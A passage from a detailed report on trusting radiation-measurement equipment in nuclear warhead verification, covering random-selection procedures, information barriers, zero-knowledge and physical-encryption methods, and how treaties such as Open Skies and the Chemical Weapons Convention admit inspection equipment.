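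Complete commercial instruments have also become less suitable. Polack, Brubaker and colleagues (2020) write in *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification* that a commercial detector with few functions might have been acceptable for secret measurements twenty years earlier. Most commercial detectors now come with smartphone interfaces and wireless data transfer.

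The remaining option is joint development, in which both parties work out the design, share as much of the building and testing as they can, and each keep an identical reference copy. The AVNG came close to this, but MacArthur and colleagues describe it as exploring some of the issues, not as a true joint development. Jointly developed equipment also still has to be stored in someone's building when it is not in use.

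### The Los Alamos procedure

In 2012 MacArthur and colleagues proposed a procedure that lets both parties have a private look without either going last. It has six steps:

1. The parties develop the equipment together.
2. The host certifies several identical copies.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the inspection and one or more to take home. The parties store the rest under joint seal as spares.
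4. The inspector's specialists examine the copies they took home.
5. The parties test the chosen copy together at the host's site.
6. They use it to measure the warhead.

The host examines the copies in private in step 2 and certifies every one, so it doesn't mind which one the inspector picks. In step 4, the inspector privately examines copies other than the one in use, and can take them apart because they have never been near a warhead. Nobody needs to be alone with the copy in use after the host has certified it. The inspector's findings at home apply to that copy only because the host couldn't know which copies would go where.

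The order of steps 4 and 6 matters. Taking a device apart properly could take months, and the parties may not want to wait that long before measuring. But if they measure first and the specialists later find a doctored chip, no green light from that batch of devices can be trusted, and the host may already have dismantled the items. An agreement should specify whether the parties must wait for the laboratory's results before measuring.

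Step 5 is the least developed. The test objects are pieces of plutonium weighing kilograms, which the host owns and keeps. MacArthur and colleagues found it hard to see how anyone could place one in the detector without the host knowing which one it was. A generator of artificial signals would avoid this problem but leave the detector untested. They knew of no comprehensive study of what testing a host could allow on site.

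The procedure also depends on both sides keeping the copies secure. The host has to guard the copies from certification to use. The inspector has to protect the chosen copy from selection to use, and the other copies until they reach its laboratory. If the host can open the inspector's seals undetected, it can tamper with the chosen copy after selection, and letting the inspector choose no longer prevents cheating.

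### The odds of cheating successfully

Suppose the parties build ten copies, and the host secretly doctors some of them. The inspector picks one copy for use and three for specialists to take apart. The host succeeds if the copy in use is doctored and the specialists find nothing wrong with the three they take apart.

This calculation assumes that the specialists detect every doctored copy they examine. If the host doctors two of the ten copies, the inspector has a 2 in 10 chance of picking one of them for use. Nine copies then remain, eight of them clean. Of the 84 ways to pick three of the nine for examination, 56 avoid the second doctored copy. The host's chance of success is therefore 0.2 × 56/84, or about 13%.

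The host has the best chance of success with two doctored copies. One gives it a 10% chance and three give it 12.5%. With eight or more it can't succeed, because the specialists are certain to get at least one. The host also runs a large risk of being caught, since the specialists find at least one of two doctored copies 53% of the time. In another third of cases, both end up among the spares, where they could still cause trouble later.

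Taking more copies apart can't push the host's best chance below 10%; only a larger batch can do that. The host can always tamper with one copy, and if the inspector picks that copy for use, the specialists never examine it.

Assuming that specialists never miss tampering is generous, though. If they have only a 50% chance of noticing it each time they examine a doctored copy, the host can doctor all ten, so that the inspector's choice makes no difference. The host then succeeds whenever the specialists miss the tampering in all three examinations, which happens 0.5³, or 12.5%, of the time. If the chance of noticing is 30%, the host succeeds 0.7³, or 34%, of the time. The host can do better still by leaving some copies clean.

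| Chance that an examination notices the tampering | Host's success if it doctors all ten | Best number to doctor | Host's success with that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 2 | 13% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 5 | 23% |
| 30% | 34% | 8 | 36% |
| 0% | 100% | 10 | 100% |

Even this table probably overstates the inspector's chances, because it treats the three examinations as independent. A host would presumably doctor every copy in the same way. If the change is in a transistor's dopants and the specialists photograph only the metal layers, they will miss it in all three copies. If there is a 30% chance that their method can reveal the change at all, examining three copies is no better than examining one, and a host that doctors all ten succeeds 70% of the time.

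Random selection is therefore only as good as the examination that follows it. In *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues argue that it moves authentication from a few supervised hours at the host's site to the inspector's own laboratory, but isn't itself an authentication technique, though people often treat it as a panacea. They think the inspector can completely reverse engineer the hardware and software there, given enough time. That looks optimistic for modern digital chips. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography*, nobody can yet inspect them completely.

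In acceptance criteria, the size of the batch and the number of copies to take apart mean little on their own. The parties also need to measure how often the specialists notice tampering, which they can do by planting changes in practice copies. They can agree on all three numbers before the equipment exists, though they will need to measure the detection rate again for each new design.

Random selection also affects how the equipment is designed. In their paper on random selection, MacArthur and colleagues favour small modules over one large machine because modules are easier to ship home and cheaper to build in quantity. Their example is a neutron detector made of six polyethylene slabs, with a gamma-ray detector underneath. They rank small size above simplicity, because complexity matters less if the inspector can examine the module at home. But the modules can't be so small that people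 lose track of them. The inspector would also have to sample every type of module, because a host could cheat by doctoring only the one that controls the lamp.

### The UK-Norway Initiative

In 2007, Britain and Norway began to develop an information barrier together, the first such collaboration between a nuclear-armed state and one without nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars Britain from passing on anything that would help Norway build a weapon, so the partners designed their first version around cobalt-60, an ordinary radioactive source that stood in for plutonium.

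The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2010) describes two prototypes built from one joint design. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment built one, and two Norwegian institutes, the Institute for Energy Technology and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, built the other. Each had a germanium gamma-ray detector and a lightweight, battery-powered unit made from standard commercial parts. The unit showed a green or red light and then deleted its data.

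Before a measurement, the inspector could ask the host to swap any module and could take the removed one away for examination. After a measurement, every module except the one that processed the data could still be available for checks.

After both prototypes had gone through an agreed test programme, the partners tried them in June 2009 in an exercise at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. They swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed host and Britons the inspectors. The inspectors used the barrier four times, and each time it confirmed that the cobalt was present.

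But nobody authenticated the equipment in practice; the exercise's script only said that it had been done. The host supplied everything used inside the secure area, citing health, safety and security, and its staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched. If real weapons sites insist on the same rules, hosts will normally supply the equipment, and inspectors will need something like the Los Alamos procedure. The exercise is good evidence that such a box can be used in a working inspection, but it gives an inspector who suspects the host no reason to trust the result shown by the box's light.

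The exercise also tested custody in practice. The host supplied the seals, so the inspectors added glitter in glue to each one, making a random pattern that the host couldn't copy. They photographed the patterns and later compared the pictures on their own computers by switching between them. This worked very well, but the seals themselves were less satisfactory. Some began to peel off painted walls, applying and checking so many took a long time, and the inspectors found the vehicles almost impossible to seal. The host's supervision also lapsed when inspectors outnumbered its staff, which gave some of them the chance to take measurements unsupervised.

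In a second exercise, at a British site in December 2010, the UK played the nuclear-armed host and Norway the non-nuclear inspector. It went worse for the inspectors than the first. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the British hosts would not discuss how the warhead container was built, so the Norwegians couldn't judge how well the seals or the detector would work on it. They also couldn't rule out that the host would fool the measurement. They knew everything about the measuring equipment but too little about the container and the building, and they left without a suitable inspection plan.

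The partners then replaced cobalt with plutonium, measuring samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland in autumn 2012. They improved the analysis and tested it in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples, which gave them a basis for estimating the box's error rate in a laboratory. They also wrote the software in both Ada, a high-level language, and assembly code, which is much closer to what the processor runs, to find out whether one version was easier to authenticate.

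By 2015 the barrier could check an isotope ratio, but the partners called it a research tool and warned that several factors would make it hard to use in the field. Reistad (2016), in *Disarmament Verification*, described the whole area as "scientifically unexplored", with few laboratories and test facilities. Norwegian researchers have since re-examined the method in *Investigating the method of UK* (Reistad, Syed and colleagues, 2019) and tested information barrier methods on used reactor fuel in *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (Syed, Hustveit and colleagues, 2021).

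The partners recommend starting a joint design with a thorough specification of the data to collect, the analysis, the hardware and the software, which supports agreeing early. But they also found that equipment designed without a particular treaty in mind may be hard to use under one, and that the risks authentication must address can't be determined separately from the inspection procedures. For example, a box might need to resist eight hours of tampering if the procedures leave it alone with the host overnight. So the parties can settle the functions and test methods early, but they have to revisit the list of attacks once they know how inspectors will use the equipment.

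Britain and Norway are also allies, and neither stood to gain from a false green light. Their project shows that two governments can design a barrier together without passing on weapon secrets, but rivals might find it harder to agree on a design.

### Hardware from the host, firmware from the inspector

Another approach is to divide the device into modules, so that each party supplies the part it worries about most. *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018) proposes a design in which one party can supply such a module and the other can still trust it.

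*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) describes a concrete design with a "red" side, which processes the secret measurement, and a "black" side, which receives only the non-secret result and shows it to the user. An American system had the same division more than twenty years ago. The 2024 design changes who supplies the parts. The host provides the red side's hardware, and the inspector provides its firmware, the program that runs on it. Each party also brings its own black side.

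Because the host built the hardware, the inspector can't hide a transmitter or an extra memory chip in it. The host can't change the rule that turns a measurement into green or red, which is in firmware the inspector wrote, or rewire the lamp, which the inspector brought.

The split also eases the problem of the last look. The host could study the inspector's firmware for months, record its hash, and use the hash to check on the day that the inspector is loading the same program.

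The host still has to check the inspector's firmware, and the inspector has to check that the host's chip runs it as written. The firmware could leak a secret through the permitted result, for instance by delaying it by a millisecond for every ten grams of plutonium, so the host needs the source code and a rule on timing. A chip with a hidden circuit could ignore the firmware and send "pass" to both black sides, so the inspector would still want to pick the host's boards at random and take some apart. The odds in the table above would apply.

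The same project is meant to spare the parties a separate approval procedure for every instrument. Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications*, chose a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal circuits users configure after manufacture. They expect it to contain fewer unneeded functions than a microprocessor, and the same hardware could serve different sensors. But someone could also load malicious firmware onto it, so the parties would have to control who can load firmware and when.

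### A modular architecture agreed in advance

Polack and colleagues argue for reusable hardware because treaty talks are too short for a full engineering cycle, and a device built beforehand for one purpose may not match what the negotiators eventually allow. They propose agreeing instead on an architecture that specifies the function, connections, permitted inputs and outputs, and recommended tests for each type of module. Either party could then develop modules that conform to it.

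Polack and colleagues compared four existing radiation detectors and found that all four consist of roughly the same six modules: a power supply, a detector, electronics that shape its signals, a histogram builder, a processor and an output. The histogram builder sorts the signals into bins, for example by energy, and counts them. The processor compares the counts with a threshold or a stored pattern, and the output shows the result.

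Data may flow only from the detector towards the output, so a rigged processor can't send a command back to the detector to operate a hidden switch. The processor also receives only the counts, not the raw signals, and the designers can limit the number of counts by using few bins. One of the four systems records 1,024 energy channels but uses just 16 in its analysis. If the histogram builder produced only those 16, an untrustworthy processor would have much less to leak.

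The parties could also alternate in supplying the modules along the chain. For example, the host could supply the detector, the inspector the shaping electronics, the host the histogram builder and the inspector the processor. Each party's modules would then largely sit between the other's, so each could check the inputs and outputs of the other's modules with ordinary laboratory instruments such as oscilloscopes.

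Some evidence suggests that reuse works. Around 2000, Sandia used the same trusted processor in two systems that made quite different measurements. This saved design costs and let the systems share authentication procedures. The wider architecture was still a concept in 2020, and its most distinctive modules had yet to be built and tested. It also suits instruments that produce histograms, so a better detector of that kind could be added without a new design, but a tool that works on another principle might not fit at all.

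Polack and colleagues expect that the parties can trust the assembled system if they authenticate each module separately. That seems too strong, because one-way data flow only stops commands that travel backwards. A trigger can still arrive with the data, so a rigged processor could recognise familiar test sources by their histograms. The tests, first of the module and then of the assembled device, therefore have to include inputs that the processor's supplier couldn't predict.

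## Measuring without trusting shared electronics

Almost thirty years of research had produced no viable and widely accepted information barrier, according to *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019), a study from Hamburg and Princeton that reviewed the main prototypes. No system had met both of the study's conditions for success, which were that a host would let it measure secret items and that an inspector would have high confidence in the result. The inspector might need access to the equipment afterwards to have that confidence.

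Some of the prototypes measure attributes. Others compare an item with a template, which is a stored measurement of a reference item that both parties accept as genuine.

| System | Method | Main processors |
|---|---|---|
| CIVET (Brookhaven National Laboratory, from the late 1980s) | Attributes | Intel 186 |
| American demonstration system of 2000 | Attributes | Intel 386 and 486 |
| American system of 2005 to 2008 | Attributes | PC processor with Windows XP, plus an 8-bit microcontroller |
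| TRIS (Sandia) | Template | 586-class PC processor |
| UK-Norway Initiative | Attributes | 8-bit microcontroller |
| IBX (Princeton, 2015) | Template | Modern 866-megahertz chip with Linux |

Kütt and Glaser, who were promoting an alternative, found that all of the designers ended up with relatively complex hardware or software, though most had wanted simplicity. Engineers are only partly to blame, because no treaty has ever required an information barrier, so no government has had to accept or refuse one.

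Glaser (2018), in *Hardware Security at the Limit*, says designers can keep electronics out of the critical part of the measurement and rely on physics to hide the secret, or they can use electronics so old that sabotage is implausible. Both methods compare an item with a reference item. This has an advantage over checking attributes, because plutonium cut into pieces can still pass a mass threshold, but no piece would match an intact core.

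### Comparing warheads without measuring them

A zero-knowledge proof shows someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers devised such proofs for computers, and Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a physical version in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014).

A neutron source stands on one side of the warhead and a set of detectors on the other. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads each detector with a count that should bring every detector to the same total after the measurement. The detectors are glass tubes of gel full of superheated droplets. When a fast neutron hits a droplet, the droplet turns into a lasting, visible bubble, so bubbles from the preload and the measurement add up without any electronics.

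Suppose each of three detectors would collect 1,000 bubbles with nothing in the way.

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count through a genuine warhead (secret) | 400 | 700 | 550 |
| Host's preload (secret) | 600 | 300 | 450 |
| Total for a genuine warhead | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total for a fake that lets more neutrons through to detector 2 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 |

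The inspector sees only the totals. In practice, these vary around 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 32, the square root of 1,000, so a total of 1,100 is roughly three standard deviations too high. If the warhead is genuine, the inspector sees the same kind of totals as an empty room would give.

The host makes the preload with neutrons too, so that the scatter in the totals doesn't reveal the measurement either. If the host put exactly 600 bubbles in detector 1, only the 400 from the measurement would vary, and the totals would scatter by 20 instead of 32. After enough measurements, the inspector could calculate the 400 from that scatter.

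A cheating host could prepare a preload that matches the fake, with 200 bubbles in detector 2. The inspector therefore brings in the reference warhead. The host prepares one set of detectors for each object, and the inspector decides at random which set goes with which object. If the host has made one honest set and one false set, there is a 50% chance that the sets are matched with the wrong objects. Detector 2 then shows 900 for the reference and 1,100 for the fake.

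The host might compromise by putting 250 bubbles in detector 2 of both sets. The totals would be 950 and 1,050 whichever way the inspector assigned the sets, and the inspector would probably miss the difference in a single round. Over ten rounds, though, the fake's total would be 500 bubbles too high, compared with a scatter of about 100.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues calculated the odds for larger groups in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). Suppose nine fakes stand next to one genuine reference, and the host has prepared nine false sets and one honest one. The host needs the honest set to end up with the reference, which has a 10% chance. If a mismatch goes unnoticed 10% of the time, the host escapes detection 19% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1). Further rounds reduce that figure.

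They also tested the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, with five-centimetre cubes of aluminium and steel as the "warhead" and seven detectors behind it. For each arrangement of the cubes, they added up ten exposures of about four minutes each, which should give a total of 1,191 bubbles per detector. An arrangement identical to the reference gave totals that chance would produce 47% of the time. When they swapped the left and right sides, or added or removed one steel cube, that probability fell below one in a trillion.

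Replacing one steel cube with an aluminium one was harder to detect. Chance alone would produce a deviation that large 1.3% of the time, so this fake fails if the parties set the cutoff at 5% but passes at 1%. But with a 5% cutoff, one in twenty genuine items would also fail. Philippe and colleagues suggest a tighter criterion or repeated tests for such cases.

The experiment still used a camera and commercial software to count the bubbles, and the researchers checked the software's counts by eye on large prints. These electronics are less of a problem than those inside an information barrier, because anyone can recount the bubbles.

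### Physical encryption

Two isotopes of plutonium are harder to tell apart than steel and aluminium, and fast neutrons distinguish isotopes poorly. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) therefore uses resonances, the exact energies at which each isotope absorbs radiation.

In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017) sent a beam of high-energy photons through a test object and onto a metal foil. The more uranium-238 the object contains, the fewer photons of the right energy reach the foil and make the foil's uranium glow. Shielded detectors record only the light from the foil. The host chooses the foil and keeps its composition secret, so the inspector can't calculate what is in the object. But two identical objects give the same signal with the same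 foil.

The researchers used a stack of depleted uranium plates between layers of plastic as a stand-in for a warhead. When they replaced all the uranium with lead, the signal changed by 7.9 to 10.7 standard deviations. Replacing half the uranium in a thicker stack changed the signal by 4.6 standard deviations, while remeasuring a genuine object on another day changed it by 1.7. They suggest an alarm threshold of 3 to limit misses or 5 to limit false alarms, though the half-lead fake would have passed at 5.

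These measurements took about an hour per object. Real warheads are thicker, and the researchers estimate that measuring one at a dedicated facility costing about $5 million would take 15 minutes to five hours per orientation.

Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, used slower neutrons and a secret filter in the beam. If the signal corresponds to a total of ten millimetres of plutonium, the warhead could account for seven and the filter for three, or each for five, so the inspector learns only an upper limit on the plutonium in the warhead. A dishonest host could fill the filter with material that blocks the whole beam, so the parties would have to agree on a minimum count.

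Their tests show that one viewing angle isn't enough. A box of molybdenum and tungsten passed as a cylinder of the same length when the beam hit it head-on, but failed at 45 and 90 degrees. The host must supply a new filter for each angle, or the inspector could work out the shape by comparing the measurements. Rotating the objects would still not distinguish two hollow spheres with equally thick walls and different radii, so the inspector would also have to move them sideways.

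Neither MIT method is zero-knowledge, because the inspector keeps real data in scrambled form. In *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026) reconstructed the layers of simple spheres from 1,030 simulated single-number readings, each with 1% noise. They left out the encrypting foil, so this doesn't break the MIT scheme, but it is another reason to limit the number of measurements per item.

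### Sandia's objections

In September 2014 Sandia National Laboratories brought together specialists in cryptography, radiation detection and arms control to examine the Princeton proposal. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, liked the inspector's last-minute choice and thought it could be useful with other kinds of detector. Their main objection was that the method shows only that objects are the same, so every comparison would succeed even if all the containers were empty. The reference must first be shown to be a real warhead, which in their view moves the problem to an earlier step. The reference must also be present at every later inspection, so the parties have to guard it for as long as the inspections last.

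Repetition is another difficulty. Two computers can run a round of a zero-knowledge proof in seconds, but a round with warheads may take hours. With one reference and one inspected item, a cheating host has less than a 1% chance of picking the right pairing in all of seven rounds. Reducing that chance to below one in a million takes 20 rounds, or 40 measurements, which at an hour each would take a full working week for one warhead. If each measurement has a 1% false alarm rate, an honest host would also have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm in those 40 measurements.

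False alarms are worse here than with a red lamp because they can reveal secrets. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that any result that isn't flat exposes part of the preload. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the three detectors in the example would show 600, 300 and 450, and the inspector could subtract these from 1,000 to get a picture of the warhead. A slight misalignment would reveal the edges of its parts. MIT's *For Nuclear Weapons Reduction, a Way to Verify Without Revealing* (2018) presents this kind of leak as a deterrent, since a host that submits a fake gives away its own design, but an honest host would also give away its design if a technician bumped the table.

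For the same reason, the inspector can't ask to see the equipment reject a fake. The parties could run that test using unclassified objects and a preload made for those objects, but this would check only the detectors, not the secret preload. Marleau and colleagues also suggest pooling the counts without recording which detector each came from. This would hide the picture, but they don't know whether the remaining scatter would still reveal something.

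*Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols* (Marleau, 2015), presented at a meeting in Beijing that December, argues that certification and authentication apply to the whole system, not just the hardware. A bubble detector has no chip to tamper with, but the inspector still needs to know that a relevant measurement took place and that the result is true. Philippe and colleagues' procedure partly meets this need by having each party monitor the neutron source with its own instrument and by allowing the inspector to have detectors reset and retested afterwards.

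### CONFIDANTE

Marleau then worked on CONFIDANTE, a method that needs no preload. Sandia National Laboratories' *Overcoming the Trust Barrier in Nuclear Weapons Verification Measurements* (2017) describes a single neutron detector inside a rotating cylinder with holes. Wherever one half of the cylinder has a hole, the opposite half is solid. The reference stands on one side and the inspected item on the other, and the detector counts the neutrons they emit.

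Suppose a hole faces one part of the reference and lets through 100 neutrons a second, while solid material blocks the matching part of the inspected item. Half a turn later, the hole faces that part of the inspected item and solid material blocks the reference. If the items are identical, the detector counts 100 a second both times. If 80 a second come through from the inspected item, the count alternates between 100 and 80 as the cylinder turns.

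The detector never contains a secret image, so the inspector can control it and watch the data live. In a test at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, two identical half-spheres of plutonium dioxide gave a steady rate, and two different objects did not. *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2024) reports a later test of a two-dimensional version with a spherical mask.

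This is a good answer to the complaint that the host controls too much of the measurement, but CONFIDANTE still needs a genuine reference. Vavrek and colleagues noted in 2017 that nobody had shown it could detect an ordinary neutron source of the same shape and strength as a warhead. Misalignment can also reveal outlines. Sandia's remedy is to reduce the data to a single number that shows whether the rate is steady. If the host won't let the inspector see anything else, some device has to calculate that number out of sight, and the parties must again trust a small information barrier.

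### Old processors and circuits without software

Kütt and Glaser kept the information barrier but built it around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor, designed in the 1970s, has about 4,200 transistors, while a modern one has billions. They argue that nobody at the time could have planned to sabotage a warhead detector that didn't exist yet, and that such a weak computer has little room for hidden functions.

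Their prototype collects 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them into twelve broad energy ranges and compares the result with a template. At the count rate they expect in an inspection, this takes two to three minutes. They measured a cobalt source 150 times, then added a weak caesium source and measured the two together another 150 times. The two sets of results were clearly separate.

The argument from age is convincing only if the chip really dates from the period. Manufacturers still produce the 6502, and a host could put a doctored new chip in an old case, so Kütt and Glaser plan to examine chips with X-ray microscopes or confirm their age. Examining a 6502 is much more practical than examining a modern chip, because its parts are larger and enthusiasts have mapped the whole circuit.

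The 6502's age doesn't protect the software, because the program is new and even a processor that old can run the few instructions a hidden switch needs. The program's size is a better safeguard, since at about 4,000 bytes it is short enough for both parties' experts to check every instruction. The argument from age also doesn't cover the prototype's two purpose-built circuit cards, one of which has a commercial high-voltage module.

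In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) object that old computers still have programs and stored data to authenticate. Their device has neither and consists of about 500 simple components, such as resistors and single transistors, which inspectors can X-ray or cut open. Raw detector signals pass through only 15 of these components.

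The device sorts neutrons by arrival time, since slower ones arrive later. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons that arrive about 56 microseconds after each pulse, so the circuit counts those that arrive between 54 and 58 microseconds. It also counts those that arrive between 95 and 105 microseconds, where neither uranium-235 nor uranium-238 has a resonance. Dividing the first count by the second exposes a host that replaces the uranium with something that absorbs neutrons of all energies. The ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations.

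The neutron generator was less reliable than the circuit. On some days its output varied by more than 15%, and the researchers based their result on the two stable days. That is reasonable in a laboratory, but under a treaty, a host could dismiss any unwelcome result by claiming the generator was unstable. The parties would have to agree beforehand on when they may discard a measurement. The generator, the detector and its power supply still need authentication, which is Marleau's point about the whole system.

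To guard against doctored equipment, Engel and Danagoulian suggest that the inspector supply *n* copies and the host take apart all but two. The chance that two doctored copies both survive is 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or about 2% for ten copies. However, a single doctored copy among the ten would survive 20% of the time, and one may be enough to leak a secret.

### Which tests disappear and which replace them

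Each approach removes some of the tests that an ordinary information barrier needs, and adds others.

| Approach | Tests it removes or reduces | Tests it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Preloaded bubble detectors | Searches for leftover memory, hidden programs and altered chips in the detector | Genuine reference; alignment; neutron dose; random assignment and number of rounds |
| Encrypting foil or filter | Proof that the electronics hide the raw data | Genuine reference; same foil for both items; new foil for each angle; minimum count; limit on measurements |
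| CONFIDANTE | Checks of a secret preload | Genuine reference; alignment; proof that the two halves of the mask are exact opposites |
| Old processor | Much of the search for sabotage by the chip's maker | Age or layout of each chip; genuine reference for the template |
| Circuit without software | All tests of programs and stored data | Check of every component; time windows; stability of the neutron source; genuine reference |

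The most important addition is proof that the reference warhead is real. If it is a fake, the equipment can pass every test and still approve a whole stockpile of fakes. Engel and Danagoulian propose that inspectors and hosts visit a missile base without notice, pick a warhead at random and take it under joint custody to the measurement site. This assumes that a state would not arm its missiles with fakes. It works less well for a type of warhead that is no longer deployed, and each type needs its own reference.

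Negotiators could agree on such a rule before anyone chooses a detector, because all these approaches need it. They could specify how much notice the host gets, who draws the lot, how both parties guard the warhead and what happens if a seal breaks.

How closely two warheads must match is harder to settle. Genuine warheads differ slightly in age and machining. Engel and Danagoulian estimate that their method would tolerate differences of ten years in age and about a millimetre in size, but say that an accurate figure for machining requires classified data. Only the host has that data, so it could ask for a looser match than it needs. The inspector could check by picking several deployed warheads of the same type and comparing them, if the host is willing to reveal how much they vary.

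## Deciding admission and handling later changes

Once a device has passed every agreed test, an agreement can let the parties decide whether to admit it, let an international secretariat decide, or make admission automatic. Treaties on observation flights, chemical weapons and nuclear testing offer three precedents, although none makes admission fully automatic.

| Equipment | Who tests it | Who decides | Can a state refuse equipment that has passed? |
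|---|---|---|---|
| Open Skies aircraft | The owner, with any members that choose to take part | All the states that took part | Yes |
| Chemical weapons inspection equipment | Manufacturers and the secretariat | Member states approve the type, the secretariat approves the item | Only on limited grounds |
| Test ban monitoring stations | The organisation preparing for the treaty | The same organisation | A pass makes the station operational, but a host can delay its construction |
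| Test ban inspection equipment | The secretariat | Member states, once the treaty is in force | No, if it is on the approved list and fits the inspection's mandate |

### A signature after the test

Annex D of the Open Skies Treaty, as reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes the procedure for "certification", meaning joint approval here. The aircraft's owner announces a seven-day test period at least 60 days ahead, and the other members have ten days to say whether they will come. Unless they agree otherwise, at most 40 visitors may attend, with no more than four from any one state. Two weeks before the test, the owner sends them photographs and descriptions of every sensor.

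The visitors may examine the aircraft on the ground for up to three eight-hour periods. The owner must open panels where necessary and has no right to see the visitors' notes. The visitors may not alter or damage anything. After the test flight, all participants study the data together and write a report.

The aircraft is then "deemed to be certified" unless the participants can't agree on the report, so a single participant can block it. Members that did not attend may not reject it, and if no other member attends, the owner conducts the flight test alone and writes its own report. A blocked aircraft may not make observation flights until the participants resolve the issue, and the annex sets no deadline for that.

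Unanimity is harder to reach as more states take part. If each participant had a 2% chance of withholding its signature for reasons unrelated to the aircraft, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 4% with two participants and 37% with 23. The treaty did much better than that early on, when all the approvals scheduled for its first months succeeded.

### The Russian Tu-214

Under the Open Skies Treaty, members approve each type of aircraft together with its sensors. In September 2018 Russia presented a new aircraft, the Tupolev-214ON. According to TASS, it carried three digital cameras and infrared instruments and could fly 6,500 kilometres, which would help Russia observe Britain, the United States and Canada. The aircraft needed a new approval even though members had approved the same digital camera for two other Russian aircraft in 2016, as Reif (2018) notes in *U.S. Reverses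 Course on Open Skies Treaty*.

Twenty-three states took part. Twenty-two signed the report, and the United States refused.

| Date in 2018 | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2 to 11 | The participants examine the aircraft |
| September 11 | The United States declines to sign |
| September 12 | Russia accuses it of breaching the treaty |
| September 18 | A US official promises the Senate a decision within 24 hours |
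| September 19 | The United States tells the other members that it will approve the aircraft |
| September 24 | It signs at a meeting of the treaty's Consultative Commission |

The sources disagree on some of these dates. Military Times (2018) dates the refusal to September 10 and the reversal to September 18. But it also reports that the reversal came the day after the Senate hearing, which took place on September 18, so September 19 is the better date. September 11 is more plausible for the refusal, because Reif gives that date and TASS reports that the examination ended that day. TASS dates the American approval to the signature on September 24, five days after the announcement.

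The head of Russia's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, Sergei Ryzhkov, complained that the American delegation had cited direct instructions from Washington without giving reasons. Andrea Thompson, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told senators that her government had needed to consult more technical experts, and denied that it had failed to approve the aircraft. Reif points out that she did not explain what the experts had discussed or why they hadn't discussed it earlier. A State Department official later confirmed that the aircraft and its sensor met all the treaty's requirements. None of these accounts includes a specific technical objection.

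The delegation had political reasons to refuse. Washington accused Russia of violating the treaty by restricting flights over Kaliningrad, and Congress had just attached conditions to the funding for America's own digital cameras. Neither fact proves why the delegation refused.

Whether the refusal broke the treaty is debatable. Annex D doesn't require participants to sign the report or explain a refusal. But it grounds an aircraft only if the participants can't agree on what the report contains, and the United States named nothing in the report that it disputed. Reif describes the rule as requiring all member states to consent, but the annex gives no say to members that didn't take part.

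The clear criteria probably made the refusal harder to sustain. The United States was alone against 22 states, could not cite a failed test, and gave way after eight days. But this is a single case, and the stakes were low. Another dispute had already stopped all treaty flights that year, so Russia lost no flights to the delay. If the United States had kept refusing, an aircraft that met every requirement would have stayed grounded.

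### A list of approved equipment

The Chemical Weapons Convention separates approving a type of equipment from approving a particular item. Its member states, meeting as the Conference, approve a list of types. The secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, then chooses, calibrates and stores the individual items. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* calls these items "certified", but here the secretariat certifies them, not the host.

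Under Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex, the host may not stop inspectors from bringing in approved equipment that the secretariat considers necessary. The host may check each item at the point of entry and turn away anything that doesn't match the approved description or lacks the secretariat's authentication documents and devices. However, it has no general right to reconsider whether an item should be on the list of approved equipment.

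The host still has some protection. Under the OPCW's *List of Approved Inspection Equipment with Operational Requirements and Technical Specifications* (2010), every state should have access to each item well before inspectors use it on that state's territory, and may refuse any item it was denied access to. Hosts can also restrict the use of some equipment for safety or confidentiality reasons. If the reason is safety, the inspectors and the host should agree on another way to reach the inspection's goal.

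Some of the list's acceptance criteria are precise. Most equipment must work from −25 to 45 degrees Celsius and survive a vibration test equivalent to 400 kilometres in a military truck. Manufacturers must supply the test results. The criteria that matter most to the two parties are vaguer. Analytical instruments must give "a minimum of false indications", but the list gives no figure. They must also be able to suppress information unrelated to the inspection, and the list does specify that the host must be able to verify this at the point of entry.

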